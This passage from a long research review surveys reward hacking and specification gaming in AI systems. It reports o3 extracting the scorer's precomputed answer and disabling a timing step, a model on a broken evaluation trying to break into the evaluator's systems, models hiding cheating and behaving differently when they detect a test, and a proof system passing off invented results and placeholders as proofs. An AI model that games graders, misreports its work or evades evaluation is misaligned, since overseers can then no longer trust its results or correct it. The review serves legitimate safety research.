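| Checkpoint | Broke promise if grader rewards completion | Broke promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap |
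|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not make it much less honest. But documents describing a grader that rewards honesty made it honest, which suggests that its honesty depended heavily on the reward it expected. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

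Evidence from inside networks also supports this view. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents tasks that are easy to exploit differently from those that are hard to exploit, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the model was using that representation to earn reward.

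Turner argued only that reward doesn't have to become a system's goal, so none of this refutes him. But developers can't rely on reward not becoming the goal. Reward-seeking is also harder to train away than running to the right. A designer can move the coin so that running right no longer earns reward, but a model that correctly predicts the grader gives the highest-reward answer in every training case, so adding cases doesn't lower its reward. Other motives may share this property. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks.

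### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Developers train language models on many kinds of task, partly so that the models don't learn tricks that work on only one. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which this variety also makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, because working out what the grader rewards can earn reward on every task, unlike a narrow trick.

Suppose a model makes a million training attempts, split evenly among the kinds of task. Each kind has its own trick, which the model tries in one out of 100 attempts at that kind. It tries reward-seeking in one out of 10,000 attempts at any kind. If there is only one kind of task, training reinforces the trick 10,000 times and reward-seeking 100 times. With 100 kinds, training reinforces each trick only 100 times, the same as reward-seeking. With 10,000 kinds, it reinforces each trick once and reward-seeking still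 100 times. If reward-seeking started out ten times rarer, it would take ten times as many kinds of task for training to reinforce it as often as each trick. *Physics of RL* reports a boundary of this general form, roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

The example covers only the early stages of training and assumes that what the model learns on one kind of task carries over completely to the others. It also leaves out a competing general strategy, doing what the user wants, which a language model probably starts out following much more often than it thinks about graders. If the graders were always right, both strategies would earn the same reward, and the p · A formula would favour the more common one. Variety should therefore help reward-seeking win out over doing what the user wants mainly when many tasks have graders that reward the wrong thing.

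Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a way to make such arguments quantitative. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The aim is to find which pressures spread misaligned traits, so that developers can change those pressures instead of correcting the resulting behaviour.

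### How far learned hacks spread

If training can teach a general strategy, a model that learns to cheat on one task may behave badly on others. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported such an effect in November 2025. Højmark and colleagues, summarizing this and related work, write that training on open reward hacking led models to misbehave on prompts unlike those in training, because the models came to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task. "Inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable in this case, partly prevented this. It narrows the gap between what the developer asks for and what earns reward. The same hack, with the same reward, therefore taught the model something different when the instruction changed.

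Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to exploit their rewards. The average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points in the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in the one based on Kimi K2.5. The training had rewarded cheating, not comprehensions, so the models learned something broader than a list of tricks.

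*Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a later Anthropic experiment in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude, named "Hacker Opus", on the worst training tasks they could find, including malformed and impossible ones. The model cheated on many kinds of graded task, but on problems that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. It also refused to help with a terrorist plot. However, when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible, they could get it to do things it had otherwise refused to do.

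By contrast, Evans and colleagues had found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code made it behave immorally in general. It recommended theft and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. This model learned something like "behave badly", while the earlier one learned something like "do what the grader rewards". Each lesson fits its training data, and a developer who looked only at performance on those data could not have predicted how far either would generalise.

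### Is network size the cause?

These experiments provide good evidence that one reward is compatible with several strategies, but much weaker evidence that the problem is worse in larger networks. The o3 checkpoints differ in how much reinforcement learning they had received, not in size, so the growing grader gap is evidence about training. The two hacking models do differ in size, but Kimi K2.5, which had the smaller gap, is the larger network. This doesn't show that size protects against reward-seeking either, because the models' original training also differed and Redwood judged that the Kimi model had absorbed the hacking less thoroughly.

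Fairly small language models also take forbidden shortcuts. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes experiments by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, on networks about 1/300th the size of the leading systems. The researchers gave the models maths puzzles and a file of answers that they were told not to open. Under ordinary training, which rewarded only success, the models learned to open it almost every time.

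To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train networks of several sizes on the same tasks with the same reward, stop each at the same score, and compare them on cases where the possible strategies give different results. Even this would not separate size from starting habits, because a larger language model usually begins reinforcement learning with different habits, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* found that those habits help predict what training produces. Representational freedom isn't the same as the number of parameters, so it needs a separate test. Researchers could hold size fixed and vary how many layers training may change. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* froze the early layers, but it did so to simplify its calculation, not to test whether a freer network would learn a different strategy.

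Size may still matter, because larger networks can represent strategies that smaller ones can't. An agent with two weights can learn to move toward the right-hand side of the screen instead of toward a coin, but it can't represent a grader, so it can't learn to seek the grader's approval. A larger network could learn to do that, but it could also learn to work out what a user really wants.

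## Does gaming increase with the capability of the system?

If systems game a reward by finding its mistakes, a system that searches better should find more of them. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of this prediction in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards for simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave a concern the wrong weight, for example by penalizing lane changes too little. Others replaced average journey time with average speed, or measured speed on only part of the road network.

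The study trained networks of different sizes on each proxy, the largest between 100 and 10,000 times as big as the smallest, and scored each network by the true reward. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less true reward. With four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

In the clearest case, a car has to join a motorway from a slip road. The true reward was for short journey times, and the proxy was for high average speed. Small networks learned to merge while slowing the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road permanently. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 20 cars on the motorway and merging slows all 21 cars to 22 metres per second. If the car stays where it is, the other 20 travel at 25 metres per second and the average across all 21 is 23.8, so the proxy is higher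 than if the car had merged. Over one kilometre, the 20 drivers save a total of 109 seconds, so total journey time is worse once the stationary car has waited two minutes.

The true reward probably fell so abruptly because a car either joins the motorway or doesn't. A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning of the drop.

### What made those systems stronger

Besides network size, Pan and colleagues varied training time, how finely the system could control its actions, and how good its information was. In Riverraid, where the proxy penalized jerky movement too little, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Larger networks had not made this proxy harmful, so size and training time are not interchangeable. In the traffic simulation, rounding the car's acceleration more finely lowered the true reward. In the pandemic simulation,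 testing more of the population gave the system better information, which lowered the true reward slightly.

In these last two experiments, the proxy reward stayed about the same. This is odd if stronger search is the explanation, because stronger search should raise the proxy reward. It looks more like many policies earn the same proxy reward and training happens to settle on a worse one.

Pan and colleagues group all four changes under "optimization power", which they define as the effective range of policies the system can search. This term combines several quantities that should be kept separate here. Rounding the car's acceleration to the nearest 0.1 instead of the nearest 1 gives the system about ten times as many values to choose from, which enlarges the behaviour space. A larger network has more representational freedom, and longer training applies more optimization pressure.

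Two of the five failures also depend heavily on what the researchers put into the true reward. In both, the larger networks were better at the task the proxy described, and the harm came from what the proxy left out. In the pandemic simulation, the larger network tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counted as a failure because the true reward included the political damage from restricting people before they could see a reason for it. With insulin, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more of the drug, and the true reward was the cost of treatment. At the prices the researchers used, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, extra insulin pays for itself only if it prevents at least one visit for every 4,200 units or so.

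Greater capability can also help. Another Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving and for not shooting. Larger networks trained on it flew more skilfully, survived longer and scored more points in the game, which was the true reward. Pan and colleagues found no gaming where proxy and true reward were very highly correlated, and the most gaming where the correlation was negative. This fits Karwowski and colleagues' finding that the angle between the two rewards matters more than the size of the problem. Gao and colleagues compared two sizes of language model and found that gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

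### Cheating by recent language models

Language models can cheat in more elaborate ways. In one example from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring program had already computed the correct answer for comparison, so o3 wrote code that found this answer inside the running scoring program and returned it. The code also disabled a step needed for accurate timing, which made it appear to finish almost instantly.

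In METR's tests, an early version of o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs (30 percent) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7 percent) on HCAST, a larger set of software tasks. On one RE-Bench task, where the goal was to speed up a training script, it cheated in all 21 runs. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function, though those tasks may also be harder. METR did not use its scores to train the model, so the cheating is evidence of habits that o3 learned earlier.

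The system in the boat race had no concept of a race, which could explain its circling. A similar gap doesn't explain o3's behaviour, because when METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the graphics program followed the user's intention, it answered no every time. Instructions made little difference on the training-script task. The model planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs with the original prompt, in 16 when METR added "Please do not cheat", and in 19 when METR asked it to use only methods the designer probably intended. METR had the impression that o3 cheated substantially more often than earlier models, but it had not measured those models' overall rates.

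The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether more capable models cheat more often in cybersecurity tasks, where a model has to find a hidden code by attacking a simulated system within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend as capability increased. If capability alone drove cheating, the strongest models should have cheated most often.

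*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks such as finding entries in a large log file, where the answers sometimes lay in a nearby folder that the instructions didn't mention. Success rates were fairly similar, between 76 and 89 percent, but cheating rates ranged from 0 to 13.9 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate and never cheated on the standard tasks, while o3 was almost as successful and cheated in 11.8 percent of runs. Across the 13 models, the correlation between success and cheating is about 0.26, which could easily be chance with so few models.

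In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a 25-scenario cheating test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* adds that several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were among the worst. Astra and Fable 5.2 are among the strongest models available, so in this test cheating, if anything, decreased with capability.

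### The effect of training

These rates can't show the effect of capability alone, because developers train their models not to cheat. According to NIST, the US standards agency, developers say they try to prevent reward hacking during training and to reduce it in the models they release. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra is much less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions such as getting around controls.

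A model cheats only if it finds a loophole and then uses it. Suppose a weak model finds a loophole in 10 percent of runs and uses half of those it finds, so it cheats 5 percent of the time. A stronger model finds one in 80 percent of runs, but its training has taught it to use only one in twenty, so it cheats 4 percent of the time. The stronger model cheats less often even though it finds loopholes eight times as often. The published figures give only the overall cheating rate, not how often models find loopholes or how often they use the ones they find.

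Training can also increase gaming. Thaman compared two models that DeepSeek built from the same base network. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples, cheated in 0.6 percent of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement, cheated in 13.9 percent, about 23 times as often. It was only slightly more capable, with a success rate of 81.2 percent compared with 77.8 percent for V3.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) also reports an increase in gaming, across four pairs of models tested in eight settings. One setting is a sales job in which a model can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In each pair, the later model had received reinforcement learning for reasoning, and it gamed between 32 and 170 percent more often than the earlier one. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding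 settings and 43 percent in the others. Since the training included a lot of mathematics and code, the models may have learned particular tricks or, as in the experiments on reward-seeking, a habit of doing what the grader rewards. Some of the earlier models also made too little progress in the harder settings to reach the loophole, so the later ones may simply have become competent enough to cheat.

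A cleaner way to vary capability is to let the same network reason for longer before it acts. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried this with six models, and all six gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the effect was weak. The error bars overlapped for three of the six, and every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. Two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as at any other level. This is some evidence that capability raises gaming when training stays fixed, but the effect seems much smaller than that of training.

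Low rates are also hard to interpret. METR warns that if developers penalize the cheating they detect, models may learn to cheat in ways that are harder to detect. A fall in the measured rate could therefore mean less cheating or better concealment. Asking the models doesn't resolve this, since AISI found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

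### Differences between tests

How often a system cheats can depend as much on the test as on the model. The table shows how often versions of one model, o3, cheated in different tests.

| Test | Share of runs in which o3 cheated |
|---|---|
| HCAST (METR) | 0.7% |
| Standard tasks (Thaman) | 11.8% |
| Hard tasks (Thaman) | 19.6% |
| RE-Bench (METR) | 30% |
| Training-script task in RE-Bench (METR) | 100% |

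More recent tests disagree too. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of Gray Swan's runs, but IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives 11 percent for the same model on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. Testers also count different things as cheating. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one of Gray Swan's examples, in which an agent told to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. That is bad work, but a different fault from copying an answer key.

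Thaman tested the effect of difficulty by making harder versions of each task, with more data and tighter limits on time and memory but the same loopholes. An honest solution typically took 23 steps instead of 12. All 13 models cheated more on the harder versions, with Claude Opus 4.5 rising from 0 to 1.2 percent. That increase alone could be chance, but the pattern across models is clear. A fixed test gets easier as models improve, so a stronger model may cheat less on it because it has less need to. That improvement may disappear if people give stronger models harder work.

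Models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Apollo Research found GPT-6 Astra falsified data much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but recognized much more often that it was being evaluated. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed signs of such recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in some cases the model became more likely to misbehave, which suggests that recognizing a test can make the results look too good.

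Tests could also overstate gaming, because a model that takes a task for a puzzle may treat clever workarounds as acceptable. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results* describes a small replication where o3 cheated in ten out of ten runs and showed signs of recognizing the test. Adding an instruction about the situation reduced this to three out of ten. Correcting for recognition requires knowing whether it makes a given model game more or less overall.

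Capability scores are themselves unreliable, because cheating raises them. AISI mentions that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. If testers miss some of the cheating, the models that cheat most will look more capable than they are, and cheating will appear to increase with capability even if it doesn't.

### How often and how badly

A cheating rate also leaves out how serious each case is. AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity test, which made it impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. In a table of rates, this counts the same as a model looking up a solution online. A weaker model would probably have failed earlier, so capability can make gaming more dangerous even if it doesn't make it more frequent.

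Stronger models also do more work. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents get opportunities to cheat many times a day. An agent that cheats at 0.8 percent of its opportunities, and gets 50 independent ones a day, has about a one-in-three probability of cheating at least once daily. If a developer cuts the cheating rate from 8 percent to 0.8 percent but customers use the new model for twenty times as many tasks, the number of incidents doubles.

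### Varying one thing at a time

Thaman's benchmark already separates some of the causes. Besides changing the difficulty, Thaman made the environment more secure by checking each step, protecting the scoring files and limiting which files the model could read. Across the 13 models, cheating fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the success rate hardly changed. Limiting file access alone cut cheating by 37 percent. Because the models stayed the same, this is direct evidence that a system's options affect how much it games. But Thaman tested finished models, and their training histories differ in ways that outsiders can't see.

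A fuller experiment would train the models as well. Researchers could take one family of open models in three sizes, all trained on the same text and none trained against cheating. The task could be to write data-processing programs that meet eight requirements, such as correct output, speed, security and readable code. The true reward would be the number of requirements a program meets, according to checks that the model can't see or alter. The researchers would then vary:

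- Capability, through the size of the model. They would measure it on tasks without loopholes, so that cheating can't inflate the result.
- Behaviour space, through access. The model could only submit a program, could also run commands in its own folder, or could edit any file on the machine, including the visible tests.
- Coverage, by rewarding two, four or all eight of the requirements.

This gives 27 combinations, or 135 training runs at five runs each. The researchers would track the true reward throughout training and compare models at the same KL divergence from their starting points, so that a larger model doesn't look worse just because training has moved it further. They would measure true reward on the training tasks, so there is no separate test for a model to recognize. Ideally, they would also run everything twice, once with the same tasks for every size and once with harder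 tasks for larger models, chosen so that each size can solve about half without gaming the reward.

If the main problem is that the reward omits requirements, true reward should fall late in training when the reward covers two requirements and hardly at all when it covers eight, whatever the size of the model. If the behaviour space matters separately, wider access should do harm even when the reward covers all eight, for example because models learn to edit the visible tests. An extra condition with added tools that cannot affect the score could show whether the number of options matters or only the number of loopholes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model suggests a combined effect, in which low coverage does serious harm only when the system can trade the neglected requirements for the rewarded ones. If capability is harmful in itself, larger models should lose more true reward than smaller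 ones with the same access and coverage.

Testing three model sizes might still not be enough. In the experiments of Pan and colleagues, the true reward sometimes held up as networks grew and then collapsed at the next size, so finding no drop across small open models would not rule out a sudden one in larger models.

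## Small systems that are gamed and large ones that are not

Some very small systems game their rewards, and some with enormous behaviour spaces do not. These exceptions help distinguish the senses of "dimension", which grow together in most AI systems.

### Hiding dirt on a 25-square grid

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a simulated cleaning robot whose proxy reward deliberately differs from its true reward. The robot moves on a five-by-five grid in which four squares hold dirt and one holds a disposal bin. It can step in four directions, vacuum, or cover dirt with a rug. Vacuuming picks up the dirt on the current square or, at the bin, empties the robot, which can carry only one load at a time. The true reward is 1 for each load that reaches the bin. The proxy imitates a cheap sensor by counting the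 squares that don't look dirty. It starts at 20 and can reach 24.

This tiny problem has fewer than 4,000 states, counting the robot's position, the condition of the four dirty squares and whether the robot is carrying anything. Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered dirt averaged 24.0 on the proxy and delivered nothing, while the one that took dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 and delivered 3.6 of the four loads.

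Osei then trained a small neural network on the proxy for 500 episodes of 40 steps. The trained robot ended with a proxy reward of 23 and a true reward of 0. It covered dirt twice and never delivered any. These figures disagree slightly, because a proxy reward of 23 means that three squares had stopped looking dirty, but Osei counted two. When Osei penalized a later version for covering dirt, it stopped doing so.

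The designer cares only about delivery, but delivery never changes the proxy, because a square already looks clean once the robot has picked up its dirt. Covering dirt is also quicker. With Osei's discount factor of 0.95, a point that arrives ten steps later is worth only 60 percent as much, so a robot that covers dirt and moves on scores higher than one that walks to the bin first. Osei added hints to guide the robot towards dirt and the bin, but they were potential-based, so they can't have changed which policy was best. The result shows that gaming doesn't need a large network or a complicated goal, but it comes from one layout and a gap that Osei put there on purpose, so it doesn't show how often small systems game their rewards.

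*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an early, accidental case. The bicycle had to stay upright and reach a goal, but it was rewarded for approaching the goal and not penalised for driving away, so it rode in circles. If the reward were one point per metre of approach and the goal were 1,000 metres away, riding straight there would earn 1,000 points. Each lap of a circle with a radius of 30 metres brings the bicycle about 60 metres closer before taking it away again, so 17 laps would earn about 1,020.

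### Why winning is enough in Go

A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, which allows up to about 10¹⁷² arrangements. AlphaZero learned only from the results of its games, yet it reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) recall in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

The number of options isn't a problem here because the reward measures the whole goal, which is to win. A strange or ugly move is good if it helps the program win. The program also can only place stones, so it can't tamper with the score.

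This depends on what people want from the program. Suppose a Go club used AlphaZero, with the same reward, to teach beginners. The club would want close games its members could learn from, but a program rewarded only for winning would easily beat every beginner. The behaviour space would be as large as before, and only coverage would have fallen.

### A reward that checks every step

Hubert and colleagues built AlphaProof on similar ideas to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The state consists of the available facts and the goals still to prove. An action is a text command that Lean tries to carry out. Each command subtracts 1 from the reward, and an attempt ends when the proof is complete or the computing budget runs out. If a proof splits into branches that need three and five more commands, they subtract 5 in total, not 8, because only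 the longest branch counts. This encourages the system to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

Mathematicians care more about whether a proof is valid than about how short it is. Despite the length penalty, an invalid proof can't earn a higher reward by being short, because the network learns only from proofs and disproofs that Lean has verified. Lean lets people use the placeholder "sorry" to leave a gap in a proof and fill it later, but AlphaProof's environment rejects any command that uses it. A final check runs the whole proof through the standard version of Lean and confirms that it uses no axioms beyond three accepted ones.

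At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. Together with a separate system for geometry, it scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal.

A less thorough reward might have produced bluffing. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) studied AlphaProof Nexus, a newer system in which a language model writes the Lean proofs. On problems it failed to solve, the system often moved the whole difficulty into a helper statement that reworded the theorem slightly, and marked that statement "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. It did this even when the prompt told it not to. It also relied on invented results that it presented as known. Lean accepted none of these attempts as proofs, although other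 language models had ranked them as the most promising attempts at those problems. The rankings weren't necessarily wrong, since there was no complete proof to rank higher, but a reward based on plausibility alone would have given these attempts high scores.

### Proofs of the wrong theorem

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but someone has to write the statement. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean. Contributors have corrected 291 misstatements in it. Nearly half of these misrepresented the original, for instance by leaving out a condition. Another 35 percent came from misunderstanding how Lean represents mathematical objects. One definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but Lean gives every polynomial infinitely many coefficients, and those above its highest power are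 zero, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials would have been trivially true.

A carelessly worded question can even have two provable answers. Lean rounds down when it divides whole numbers, so 1/2 is 0. If a file asks for the value of 1/2 × 2 without specifying the type of number, a system can prove that the answer is 0 by treating the numbers as whole, or 1 by treating them as fractions.

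Strong systems do prove unintended statements. AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. For two of the nine, it first proved a version that used the wrong sense of "density", and later proved the corrected version. It also solved a version of a problem from the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions, when Green had meant complex-valued ones. After Green explained this, the researchers found a possible counterexample numerically, and the system proved that it worked.

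This is literally specification gaming, although there is no sign that the system was looking for flawed statements. A flawed statement is often easier to prove than a genuine open problem, so even a few flaws can matter. In an audit of 100 statements from the collection, none of them open conjectures, 14 were unfaithful to the original, but only three made the claim weaker. Suppose 3 percent of open conjectures were weakened in this way, and a system proved all of those and 2.5 percent of the rest, roughly AlphaProof Nexus's success rate on the Erdős problems. More than half of its successes would then be proofs of the wrong statement. *Formal Conjectures* reports that people who inspect proofs and disproofs found by automated systems mainly discover misstatements. The project therefore requires a person to check any result on an open conjecture.

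Settling the statement before anyone has a proof also helps. When OpenAI proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, it used the collection's existing statement with only technical changes.

Training tolerates misstatements much better. Hubert and colleagues used a language model to turn about a million ordinary problems into 80 million Lean statements. The model translated only 60 percent of a test set of 50 olympiad problems correctly. AlphaProof could still learn from a mistranslated statement by proving or disproving it, but experts wrote the statements for the olympiad itself by hand. The reward covers the whole goal if the goal is to prove the Lean statement, but not if it is to answer the question a mathematician had in mind.

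People may also want more from mathematics than valid proofs. *AIProver* (2026) cites an expert review of a Lean formalization by Claude, which found that the model was good at repairing individual proofs but wrote poor definitions. Good definitions matter to anyone who wants to build on the work, but a proof checker doesn't reward them. Hubert and colleagues say that AlphaProof doesn't develop new theories and that teaching AI mathematical taste is an open problem. Still, formal proof makes many more goals fully checkable. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, not an example that a simple program could test.

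### A legal model that stopped answering

An automatic reward doesn't have to measure anything important. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question. A program computed the reward from the number of citations (weighted 1), legal terms (0.7) and words (0.3). It measured each count in standard deviations from the original model's average, up to a limit of three. The researchers knew the right answers and recorded the model's accuracy throughout training, but accuracy didn't affect the reward. They then tested the model on 320 other questions.

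| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

The model started out no better than chance, so it had little legal skill to lose. Its accuracy fell because it stopped giving answers. When it did answer, it was right 66 percent of the time, up from 56 percent, but this is based on only about 35 answers. On a smaller set of questions, the accuracy of the answers it gave fell instead.

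Sahoo and Shenk call this "strategic abstention" and argue formally that never answering is the best policy under their reward. Their argument mostly shows that the reward doesn't depend on whether a long response contains an answer. Answering probably lowered the reward because of a length limit. The model had to put its answer on the last line, and responses were cut off at 256 tokens. The reward for length kept rising up to about 308 words, more than 256 tokens can hold. In the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens, which often left no room for the answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't distinguish a learned preference for not answering from answers that the limit cut off. They also trained the model only once.

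In either case the proxy rose while accuracy collapsed, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts. Tokens were the limited resource, and the answer was an unrewarded attribute that used some of them. A response of only "Answer: Yes" would have scored about −1.1, while responses late in training averaged about 1.0.

### Does coverage explain the cases?

| Case | Value dimensions | Behaviour space | Coverage | Outcome |
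|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning robot | One: dirt in the bin | Under 4,000 states, six actions | None: delivery doesn't affect the proxy | Hid dirt, delivered none |
| Bicycle | Two: balance and reaching the goal | Control of one simulated bicycle | Partial: ignored riding away from the goal | Rode in circles |
| AlphaZero at Go | One: winning | Up to 10¹⁷² board arrangements | Full | Superhuman play |
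| AlphaProof | One: a valid proof | Any sequence of Lean commands | Full for the statement as written | Valid proofs, with a risk of proving the wrong statement |
| Legal model | At least two: a correct answer, clearly stated | Any text of up to 256 tokens | None | Correct answers fell from 50% to 7% |

How much of the goal the reward covered fits the outcomes in all five cases. Where the reward checked the whole goal, the system achieved it, and the one weakness of AlphaProof's reward lies in the part that Lean doesn't check. The size of the behaviour space doesn't explain the outcomes. The cleaning robot has the smallest one that we can count, and it failed completely, while AlphaProof and the legal model both choose among vast numbers of texts and only the legal model failed. Network size doesn't explain them either, since the cleaning robot's network has about 34,000 parameters, AlphaProof's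 has 3 billion and the legal model has 8 billion. Having only one value dimension wasn't enough for success, because the cleaning robot had only one.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. We would expect this gap if coverage matters, since an automatic check can cover much more of the goal in a verifiable task. But a gap in performance doesn't show how often systems game their rewards. It could also arise because developers can train systems far more on tasks that a program can grade.

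Five cases are also too few to settle the matter, especially since they were chosen partly for their outcomes. Osei's reward and the legal study's were incomplete by design. Coverage is also easier to judge after a failure. Before training, a designer might well have thought that counting clean-looking squares covered cleanliness, so coverage can predict gaming only if someone assesses it in advance. The two successes also used checks that the system couldn't interfere with. *Formal Conjectures* recommends extra tools to stop systems from changing the definitions around a statement so that Lean accepts a proof of something else. Both successes have a single value dimension, so we can't tell from them whether a reward that covered twenty would work as well.

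## Can several rewards, or weaker optimization, prevent gaming?

If rewards fail because they leave out things people value, adding those things should stop the gaming. Weaker optimization should help, even with the same reward, if the failures come from strong optimization finding the reward's errors. Researchers have tried both remedies, and the results are also evidence about the causes.

### Several numbers instead of one

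Multi-objective training gives the system a separate reward for each concern. In the recommendation example, where the squares of four attributes can add up to at most 100, the designer could reward revenue and engagement separately instead of adding them. The candidates are then the outcomes in which neither can rise unless the other falls, such as 10 and 0, 8 and 6, or 7.1 and 7.1. Diversity and well-being are zero in all of them, for the same reason as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem. Neth notes more generally that even a set of proxies can miss features that nobody can measure.

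The list of rewards must also be reduced to a single choice. The site can show a user only one feed, and the training algorithm must either take or reject a step that raises revenue by 2 and lowers engagement by 1. Anyone who picks 8 and 6 over 7.1 and 7.1 has ranked the two pairs. A list does let the designer see the options before choosing, and it allows strict priorities and minimum levels, which Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward usually can't express. Separate rewards can therefore help a designer who can't fix the trade-offs in advance, but they don't make up for a goal the designer left off the list.

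### Penalizing the ways of cheating

A constraint limits one quantity while the system maximizes another. Osei tested a version of this on the cleaning robot that hid dirt under rugs. The second robot lost 2 points each time it covered dirt and another 2 if it was still carrying a load when the episode ended.

| Result after training | Proxy only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward (maximum 24) | 23 | 23 |
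| Loads delivered (maximum 4) | 0 | 2 |
| Times it covered dirt | 2 | 0 |

The sensor can't tell these two robots apart, but only the second did any of the work. Osei also proves an exact equation for this environment:

rise in proxy = loads delivered + penalized events

The equation holds because every patch of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view ends up in the bin, under a rug or in the robot. The second robot's proxy rose by 3, but it made only two deliveries and covered no dirt, so it must have been holding a third load when time ran out. (Osei writes that it abandoned none.) That penalty may have been too weak. It applies only at the last step, and 20 steps earlier a discount factor of 0.95 reduces it to 0.7 points, less than the 1 point the robot gains by picking up the dirt.

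By the same equation, subtracting 1 point per penalized event would turn the episode's total proxy reward into the true reward. The penalties therefore supplied exactly the information the proxy lacked, which supports the view that coverage was the problem. Osei could write the penalties because this robot has only two ways to cheat, and both were known. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints in general just move the difficulty from designing a reward to designing the constraints and their weights.

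The penalties may not be the only reason the second robot did better. Osei also trained it for 800 episodes instead of 500 and drew half of every training batch from 20 demonstrations of proper cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's deliveries fell back towards the first robot's level. A penalty can lower the reward for hiding dirt without helping the robot find the long route to the bin.

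### Asking several reward models

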